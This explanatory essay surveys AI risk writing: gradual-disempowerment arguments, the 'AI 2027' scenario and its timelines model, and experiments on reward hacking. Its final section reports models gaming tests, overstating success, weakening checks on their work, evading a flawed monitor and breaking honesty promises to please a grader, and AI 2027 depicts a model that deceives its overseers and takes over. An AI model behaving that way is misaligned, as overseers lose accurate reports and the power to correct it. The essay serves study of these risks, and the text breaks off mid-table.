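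Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without meeting. The executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement.

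He argued that small imperfections matter because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero, while 1 stays at 1. The example assumes that errors compound and that nobody corrects them. If the board met after every thousand decisions and corrected all the errors, alignment would never fall below about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.905). Regular meetings therefore matter much more than small imperfections, and Critch's story is about why boards might give up those meetings.

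Christiano didn't accept that such an executive was only slightly misaligned. A system that keeps its owners happy whenever they check, while drifting ever further from what they want, seemed to him a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. One commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard the meetings would be. In that commenter's view, the executive was nearly aligned and competition was the real problem if a small team could do the job in a few days, but Christiano was right if the job took as much effort as training the system in the first place.

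They also disagreed about how strong the competition would be. Critch feared that actors who cared only about gaining resources would outcompete those who also cared about things like good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if the world reinvested 99% of its income on average and one person reinvested only 95%, that person's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

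If everyone earns the same rate of return, the fall is only about a third, which helps his case. Someone who spent half their income would keep only about 1% of their original share, but they would still be about a hundred times richer than when they started. The danger for such people is that others might outbid them for things that don't grow with the economy, like farmland, or take what they own. Christiano named insecure property and war as the most likely ways for competition to do harm, and wanted to discuss the treaties that would prevent them.

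Critch then suggested that the productive parts of different societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies as a whole could. Christiano asked for an example. If American and Chinese makers of some product shared their methods freely, they would make more of it, but an American firm that gave away its methods would lose to one that sold them. Critch never gave a convincing example.

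Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. A few countries hold most of the world's economic and military power, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If these governments had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race in which two or more cultures gradually gave up control until humanity went extinct. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most.

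Another commenter came closest to describing a disaster with well-aligned systems. In this scenario, leaders delegate military decisions to AIs that honestly want to help but are bad at bargaining. The AIs commit their countries to automatic retaliation and convince their leaders in good faith that this is wise. Shulman doubted that AI powerful enough to run a war would be so bad at predicting one. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see an AI do well at many other jobs and assume it was good at this one too.

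Christiano's argument about the production web itself is stronger than Critch's. Critch wrote that the firms' true objectives were opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices, which describes misaligned AI. But Critch's story explains better than Christiano's objection why people would use such AI and keep using it. Rohin Shah, summarising both stories for his newsletter, thought that poor coordination and poor alignment both made this kind of disaster much more plausible. If he had to choose, he would have put more technical researchers on alignment.

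Christiano thought aligned AI would remove this danger, but not every danger. It remained unclear how an economy could come to work against people's interests if every machine in it followed instructions.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) proposes an answer. It argues that economies, cultures and states have never been fully aligned with human interests. These systems have served people reasonably well partly because people control them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because they couldn't run without people. A company needs workers, a song needs singers and listeners, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do what those people do, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate control loses much of its force.

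In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then takes over decisions about what to buy, build and invest in. People lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

The argument about culture in "Gradual Disempowerment" is less obvious and probably more original. Ideas and customs have always spread by competition, and some of the winners have been harmful. But a movement that left its members starving or dead had nobody to work, fight or recruit for it, so cultures had to keep people alive and productive. Once machines can write books, make films and talk to each other, a culture hostile to people could still spread.

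Meanwhile, the state comes to rely on AI to advise on laws, draft them and carry them out, though politicians remain formally in charge. Officials may start to see human decisions as inefficient or as a security risk, and the result is a government that works well but no longer depends on human participation.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that each of these changes makes the others easier. Wealthy automated firms can pay for persuasion and lobbying. A culture that admires efficiency will object less when officials hand decisions to machines, and a government that depends on automated firms will write laws that suit them. None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's six authors, said in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

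"Gradual Disempowerment" is close to Critch's view, but it doesn't require firms with strange objectives, as his does. It also differs from Part I of the 2019 essay, where AI systems actively deceive people to hit their targets.

### An illustration: who pays for the state?

This example uses invented numbers to show how a state's incentives could change. A country taxes wages at 30% and automated firms' profits at 25%, and has no other revenue. Amounts are in billions a year.

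| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Profits of automated firms | 40 | 800 | 3,000 |
| Tax from wages | 300 | 150 | 30 |
| Tax from automated firms | 10 | 200 | 750 |
| Total revenue | 310 | 350 | 780 |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike | 48% | 21% | 2% |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of automated firms leave | under 1% | 11% | 19% |

In the early stage, a government that angers workers risks losing nearly half its income, but it can ignore the automated firms. By the late stage, losing a fifth of those firms would be a crisis, and the government can ignore the workers.

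Suppose the government can also spend 20 billion on schools, which would raise wages by a tenth. Early on, this brings in an extra 30 billion in tax, so even a selfish treasury would fund them. In the middle stage it brings in 15 billion, and in the late stage only 3 billion. The treasury would now save money by closing the schools, although it is more than twice as rich as before.

This example doesn't require officials to dislike schools or workers, or any AI to misbehave. But the table covers only the treasury's incentives. Workers can still vote, and 780 billion would pay for excellent schools if they voted for them. Governments that live off oil have similar incentives, and many have treated their citizens badly. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need for taxpayers, although Norway still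 needs its people for nearly all other work.

### From preprint to position paper

The paper's second version appeared at ICML in July 2025 as a position paper. Its new title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a claim, while the January version's subtitle, *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, only named a topic. The title presumably became blunter because position papers are expected to argue for a view. Ngo and his co-authors, by contrast, made their wording milder when they took their argument to a conference.

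The two abstracts make the same argument in nearly the same order, and both say only that the process *could* lead to an irreversible loss of human influence. Only one change is substantive. The January abstract says that AI might pursue bad outcomes more aggressively *to the extent that* existing systems rewarded them, while the ICML abstract says that AI may amplify "existing misalignments with human preferences", which assumes that some misalignment already exists.

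*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't support its premise that society's systems are fairly well aligned with people today. If those systems already serve many people badly, it is harder to say what AI would take away. The ICML paper is eleven pages long, which leaves little room for a history of how well economies and states have treated people.

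### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, published the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepted that people would stop earning wages, but argued that if AI systems didn't earn wages either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, developers could keep copying them, which might push those wages down to the cost of running a computer. And if AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

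In the illustration above, the late-stage profits of 3,000 billion would belong to someone. Davidson concluded that the economic argument points to a few people becoming extraordinarily powerful, not to everyone losing power. People with money would also decide which films and ideas succeed. Anyone AI manipulated would visibly do badly, and he expected others to copy the people who were flourishing.

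But ownership depends on courts, police and officials who are willing to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same institutions gradually lose their reasons to serve people. Davidson's objection is therefore strongest if the state remains loyal to human owners, which is more likely if they are still rich and influential. Because the owners' wealth and the state's loyalty support each other, the feedback between them could protect people as well as disempower them, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

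Davidson found it especially hard to see how the people at the top could lose control. A few dozen people run the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies. If they had solved alignment, they could ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether they were heading for disaster. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Shulman had made much the same argument against the production web. Another critic thought cooperation wouldn't even be necessary, since shareholders and board members who want to keep their power will vote against giving it away.

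One defender of the paper asked who exactly would consult this honest assistant. He imagined it confirming that the user was losing power and that the government needed massive reform, then explaining that it couldn't advise on how to achieve this because government-aligned overseers were monitoring it, and offering mental health tips instead. An assistant that serves its user faithfully within the rules can still be useless for helping the user change those rules. The joke applies most to ordinary citizens, and does little to explain how a president or the head of an AI company would lose power.

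Davidson also tried to build the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers don't like hearing that they are giving up their future, so they choose AIs that play it down. These customers also adopt beliefs that excuse their choices, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that an AI's wish for paperclips is as good as anyone else's. More sensible people find this distasteful and build fewer AI companies, so their influence shrinks.

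His case requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power, and he doubted this would last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment for years. If fairly well aligned, they would probably solve the problem, but if badly misaligned, they would sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He also thought people could put off much of the work on gradual disempowerment, since they would understand the problem better as it unfolded. He guessed that total disempowerment with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

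Zvi Mowshowitz took nearly the opposite view. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he called gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers align AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he thought humans were unlikely to survive it for long. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post sided with the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, who, as he understood them, saw it as a real problem but not an existential threat by itself. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges the disagreement in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* and still recommends that more people work on the question.

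Some of this dispute is about definitions. If a thousand people end up owning everything and eight billion have no say, almost everyone has lost power, but some humans still control the future. Davidson would call this concentration of power. For most people it would differ little from all humans losing control, but the distinction matters for prevention. Antitrust law and a wider distribution of shares might stop a small elite from taking everything, but they wouldn't help much if shareholders no longer controlled the machines.

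### Would people let it happen?

Davidson wanted much more detail about the mechanism. He asked for examples of harmful things that firms or states would have strong reasons to do, such as ending food production, and for an estimate of how strong those reasons would be. Without such examples, he couldn't tell whether competition would overcome the combined force of human wealth, legal authority and aligned AI. Christiano had asked Critch for the same thing four years earlier.

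In August 2026, Jedlička (2026) made a sociological version of the complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examined the paper together with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objected that both describe only positive feedback, in which each change speeds up the next. Societies also have negative feedback, because people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, organise and fight back. He wrote that in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which seemed to him contrary to most of history.

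He put this down to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He preferred a comparison from the history of warfare, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Their choice depends on what they believe about the invention. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise change events before AI itself does. Jedlička used the term *social singularity* for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological one.

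This is a fair criticism of the paper as a forecast, but it does less to weaken the claim that disempowerment could happen, because the same social forces can work in either direction. Jedlička's list includes people becoming attached to AI systems and societies getting locked into earlier choices, both of which would contribute to disempowerment. He described his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, and they don't show how often resistance would succeed.

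Critch had included some opposition in his third version of the production web. People ask their governments to shut it down, but by then this would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. The strike in the illustration would also come too late if workers waited until they had lost their jobs, since it would cost the state almost half its revenue in the early stage but only 2% in the late one. If Jedlička is right that people will react to what they expect from AI, they may act while a strike would still be effective.

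## Stories with dates: "What 2026 looks like" and "AI 2027"

Davidson's point that this kind of writing lacks specifics had come up before. In a 2021 online question session, someone asked Christiano why so few people had described concretely how AI would lead to catastrophe. His first guess was that writers know any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so they tell vaguer ones that are more likely to be true.

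He also guessed that people don't know what to do with such a story once it exists, and that writing one is slow and hard. A reader with the right background will spot a mistake that makes the story look incoherent, which he thought was demoralising, especially if people then hold the mistake against the writer's whole view. He thought, too, that many of the people keenest on predicting the future expected a takeoff so fast that they saw little to describe.

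### The price of detail

Suppose a story has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, and they rarely are. A boom in AI spending, for example, makes a chip shortage more likely. A writer can therefore be right to feel confident about each step and still be wrong about the story as a whole. Extra detail often makes a story more believable to readers, even though it makes the story less probable.

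The danger may not depend on all ten steps. If only three are essential to a story's ending in an AI takeover, there is about a 73% chance that all three happen. The other seven might be details such as the name of the leading company, the winner of an election or the month of a theft. Different stories can also share an ending. If twenty stories each have a 1% chance and at most one can come true, their shared ending has a 20% chance.

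Writing a story can also change the writer's mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the two best-known dated scenarios, explained how in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). A possibility that sounded crazy sometimes turns out to consist of steps that each make sense, while a reasonable-sounding one can have plot holes that nobody can fix. He also thought people who argue about "fast" and "slow" takeoff often talk past each other and would do better to swap stories.

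### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it for a workshop on short future histories while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He thought Christiano's stories came close to what he wanted but lacked dates, durations and numbers. He complained that most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, so he wrote the story year by year from 2022 to 2026, taking each year as given when he wrote the next.

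Kokotajlo found writing "What 2026 looks like" painful. He kept including events that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of likelier ones, and he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He invited anyone who held that against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by Jonny Spicer, is the fullest published scoring. Spicer took 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (He added up the last two totals incorrectly, as 8 and 6.) The share he judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect if errors build up. But he spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland,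 who was then working with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo went through the later chapters himself in the Asterisk interview. The table draws on both assessments and on events up to December 2026.

| Year in the story | Right | Wrong | Too vague to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but shallow; programmers start chaining prompts together | Every big developer has a giant model trained on images and video, and perhaps audio, as well as text (most were still mainly text) | "The hype is building" |
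| 2023 | Training costs over $100 million; revenue can repay it in about a year | Self-driving cars are nowhere near (San Francisco had paid driverless taxis) | Most new apps "don't actually work yet" |
| 2024 | A chip battle between the US and China; the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | The chip shortage eases; hype fades; AI propaganda floods politics; Kamala Harris wins the election | No model is "substantially bigger" |
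| 2025 | Developers care more about letting models work longer than about making them bigger; researchers set traps for AIs and argue over the results | AI first matches people at the board game Diplomacy; games are the route to useful agents | AI behaviour is "whimsical" |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work; chips are scarce | The internet splits into rival ideological territories; assistants double as video-game companions | Chatbots develop "class consciousness" |

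Some of the correct predictions had the wrong date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* noted that US limits on chip exports to China were predicted for 2024 and AI success at Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. The Diplomacy result also needs a qualification, because the human players didn't know they were facing an AI. Kokotajlo recalled that the AI's makers feared players who knew would talk it into giving up its resources.

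The 2025 chapter is the most impressive. Kokotajlo imagined models that write notes to themselves, and "bureaucracies" of models that call one another and check each other's work. Developers now call these chains of thought and agent frameworks. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for the technology he could already see, and got lucky with the exact years.

Even friendly graders have trouble with the vaguer predictions. Spicer listed the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among Kokotajlo's best predictions. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk, counted it as a miss, since developers did train some bigger models that year. Both readings are fair, because Kokotajlo never said how much bigger a model had to be to count.

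The story was most wrong about propaganda. It describes political campaigns and governments using AI to push opinions, and by 2026 a "Christian Coalition" has its own email, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo accepted that he had basically got this wrong, though he added that the effect might be as large as he had feared without anyone noticing. That is possible, but he could say the same about almost any failed prediction about influence. Spicer found the technical claims more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo also agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

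He was also too cautious in places. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the real figure is over a billion. More important, the 2026 chapter doesn't include AI systems speeding up AI research. By November 2026, that speedup was the main reason for his shorter forecasts.

"What 2026 looks like" has no chapter for 2027. Kokotajlo later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of that chapter. He found takeover difficult to write about, so he published the rest in 2021 and never went back to it. He disclosed this because readers who thought powerful AI was more than twenty years away kept telling him that the story seemed about right. He thought they hadn't noticed how close the story's version of 2026 was to disaster.

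People remember the post partly because its predictions did well, so it probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. Forecasters have written plenty of detailed futures that nobody scores. Still, Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, admitted that the post's record made her more nervous about what he wrote next.

### "AI 2027"

Four years later Kokotajlo, who had since worked at OpenAI and left, wrote the missing year with Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story month by month. It appeared on its own website on 3 April 2025 and reached politicians as well as forum users.

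"AI 2027" follows Kokotajlo's old method of writing one period and then asking what would follow. Several times, the team reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and collected comments from over a hundred readers. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that they had started the project because they knew of no good scenario that played events all the way through.

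Most of the story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models. By March OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by September a model called Agent-4 outperforms any human AI researcher. Agent-4 has learned goals of its own, and OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that it has been deceiving them about research that could expose it. Somebody leaks the news, and a committee of company and government leaders must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is close behind.

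In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor makes itself indispensable to the government and the army, makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a very small group gains enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the deadly ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

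"AI 2027" is close to Cotra's story of Alex and Magma, but it adds a rival country and dates, and its company notices something wrong. The team also published forecasts and computer code to support the dates.

### The timelines model

The code estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding job its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of two methods starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long people take to do them. A model's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

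In spring 2025 the team put this horizon at 15 minutes and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% of the probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with central guesses of a month and a half for one and ten years for Lifland. With a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaving out the further speed-up they expected from AI's help with research, their central settings give these waiting times:

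| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The shape of the curve matters more than anything else in the table. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65), so even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), after which the horizon is infinite.

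*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that the date when the time horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how good the AI is at the start. Even if today's systems could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, they would reach a ten-year horizon in just under 45 months, whereas steady doubling would take nearly 20 years. Another critic had run the full code with that starting point, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026.

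titotal had other complaints. The team had not tested what happened if the 10% were some other number. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by 3 to 30%. The second method, which the team preferred, seemed to start by fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the code ignored that curve and used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. And a graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model at all.

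He then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them. Each fits METR's data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in under a year, in ten years, at some point in between, or never.

### The authors' reply

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, later in 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo confirmed that a bug had caused the poor fit to the past and made their central date about nine months too early. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they fixed the problems the two had found and a few smaller ones, Lifland's median for the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

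They kept the superexponential curve and thought they should have given it more weight. A task's length here means the time a human takes, so an AI that is better than people at every length has an infinite horizon. AI can only get there if growth becomes faster than exponential at some point. They also argued that planning a two-year project takes much the same skills as planning a one-year project, so later doublings should be easier.

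The first argument is sound, but it doesn't address when the curve bends or how sharply, and the forecast for 2027 depends on both. The second gives a reason to expect an early bend, but it relies on intuition about tasks that no AI had yet attempted.

They also disagreed about how people should use such a model. titotal didn't object to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he had seen people base life decisions on this one. Lifland answered that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on AI timelines. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school is assuming something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, and a flawed model plus intuition seemed better to him than intuition alone. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match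 with past data.

A correction of more than two years is large for a story whose main events take place within one year. But the scenario did not depend on 2027 being the most likely date in the sense many readers assumed. On the day of publication, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

### How the dates moved

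The team has publicly revised its forecasts ever since, but not always for the same milestone. One is the *automated coder*, AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later one is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when a company would choose its AIs alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

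| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Explosive AI progress | Kokotajlo's median is 2028; the others' are later |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is 2029; Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028; Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
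| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors think 2027 likely |

Newspapers treated the first change as a retreat. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, objected to errors in such reports. About two months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer to the present.

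Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), both members of the AI 2027 team, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the story's pace. They had expected a score of 85% on a standard software-engineering test by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the story has them three to nine months apart.

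At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade depends on which measures it includes and which predictions they are compared with. Coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. One critic noted that the speed-up of AI research was 17% of what the team had predicted for that point, and that the 65% came largely from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. In July 2026 the team raised the overall figure to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published the next month, put it at roughly 70 to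 90%.

Then, on 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic, after eleven weeks of looking at internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that scores for the company's internal models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

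Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months *ahead* of "AI 2027". They now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

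In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They offered some preliminary explanations but reached no firm conclusion. Their methods for converting the new figure into a date gave central estimates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), includes people who moved their forecasts earlier and a section on the many sceptics.

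### What the dates and the code made possible

titotal could change one number in the code and watch what happened to the forecast. The team could then say what each objection was worth, nine months for one bug and 27 for the whole batch of corrections. Nobody can do that with Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and evolution. Pope and his critics argued about it for years without any way to say how far a good objection ought to move a reader.

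Dates also let people notice when events are happening more slowly than a story predicted, though a forecaster can excuse many errors by saying the events will just take longer. A story whose events happen at 65% of the predicted speed still counts as a partial success by this method, and so would one at 40%. Events that happen in the wrong order or don't happen at all are harder to excuse, as with the divided internet in "What 2026 looks like".

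Nearly all the predictions scored so far concern AI abilities, money and chips. Accurate revenue forecasts are little evidence of whether an AI like Agent-4 would acquire its own goals and hide them. "AI 2027" sets those events in 2027.

The latest revision is also harder for critics to check than the original forecast. METR's estimate of how much progress sped up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have sped up progress by between 1.08 and about 2.5 times. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Anyone can still rerun the AI Futures Project's model, but only METR and Anthropic can examine some of the evidence behind the number that changed its results most.

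## What experiments and incidents show about the essays' claims

Several of the essays make claims about what training does to a model, and by 2026 researchers could test these claims on real systems. An experiment can show that a mechanism exists, for example that training can reward a model for fooling its raters, without showing that the mechanism could cause a catastrophe.

### Systems exploit proxies

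The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI systems exploit flawed measures. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. Rogero (2026) collected recent cases for MIRI in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In one case, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a "nerdy" personality, but the model that scored its answers gave higher marks to those that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning these creatures.

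Other cases look more like cheating. In June 2026 Cursor, a coding software company, used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had found a known solution instead of working one out. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80% of runs. It cheated just as often when told not to, and in 95% of runs when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs, so the rise to 95% may be chance.

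Models also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research group, examined real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe. It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

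Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay depends on people losing the ability to correct bad measures, and two experiments from October 2026 bear on that claim. One of them, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), trained AI auditors to find bad behaviour in other models. Under the first scoring methods, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. This closely resembles Christiano's 2021 story, in which auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem.

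Rosu and Wang fixed the measure by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They included harmless models so that investigations raising false alarms would lose. A small auditor trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much more capable model, and it rarely raised false alarms. But they could do this because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves and knew which models were harmless, which nobody in Christiano's story knows.

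The other experiment concerns Cotra's warning that punishing detected cheating can teach a model which cheating goes undetected. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained models under a monitor that made systematic mistakes. Penalising whatever the monitor flagged led the models to cheat in ways it missed. Cloud then confined what the models learned from flagged examples to a separate set of parameters and deleted those parameters after training. This reduced the cheating, and sometimes ended it, while preserving the models' improvement on the intended task. The result supports Cotra's mechanism, but it also provides a specific countermeasure of the kind her title allowed for. The largest model in the main experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

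### Pleasing the grader

A model motivated by high scores behaves the same as one motivated by its developers' intentions whenever the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards the intended behaviour. This made Cotra's central claim very hard to test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

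The researchers first generated two sets of fake memos, articles and transcripts, thousands of documents in all. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers a certain style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy writes in the style it learned that the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on the model than the users do.

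The researchers needed two opposed parties because models tend to assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that a fictional European law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

They measured the difference between the copies in log-odds. If *R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants it and the other party does not, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed, the gap is

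ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

They then tested *checkpoints* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. All came from one reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The checkpoints differed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

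In the task with the starkest result, the model has explicitly promised a supervisor that it will be honest and has to break that promise to finish the job. In this setup, OpenAI's leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Change in odds |
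|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 times |
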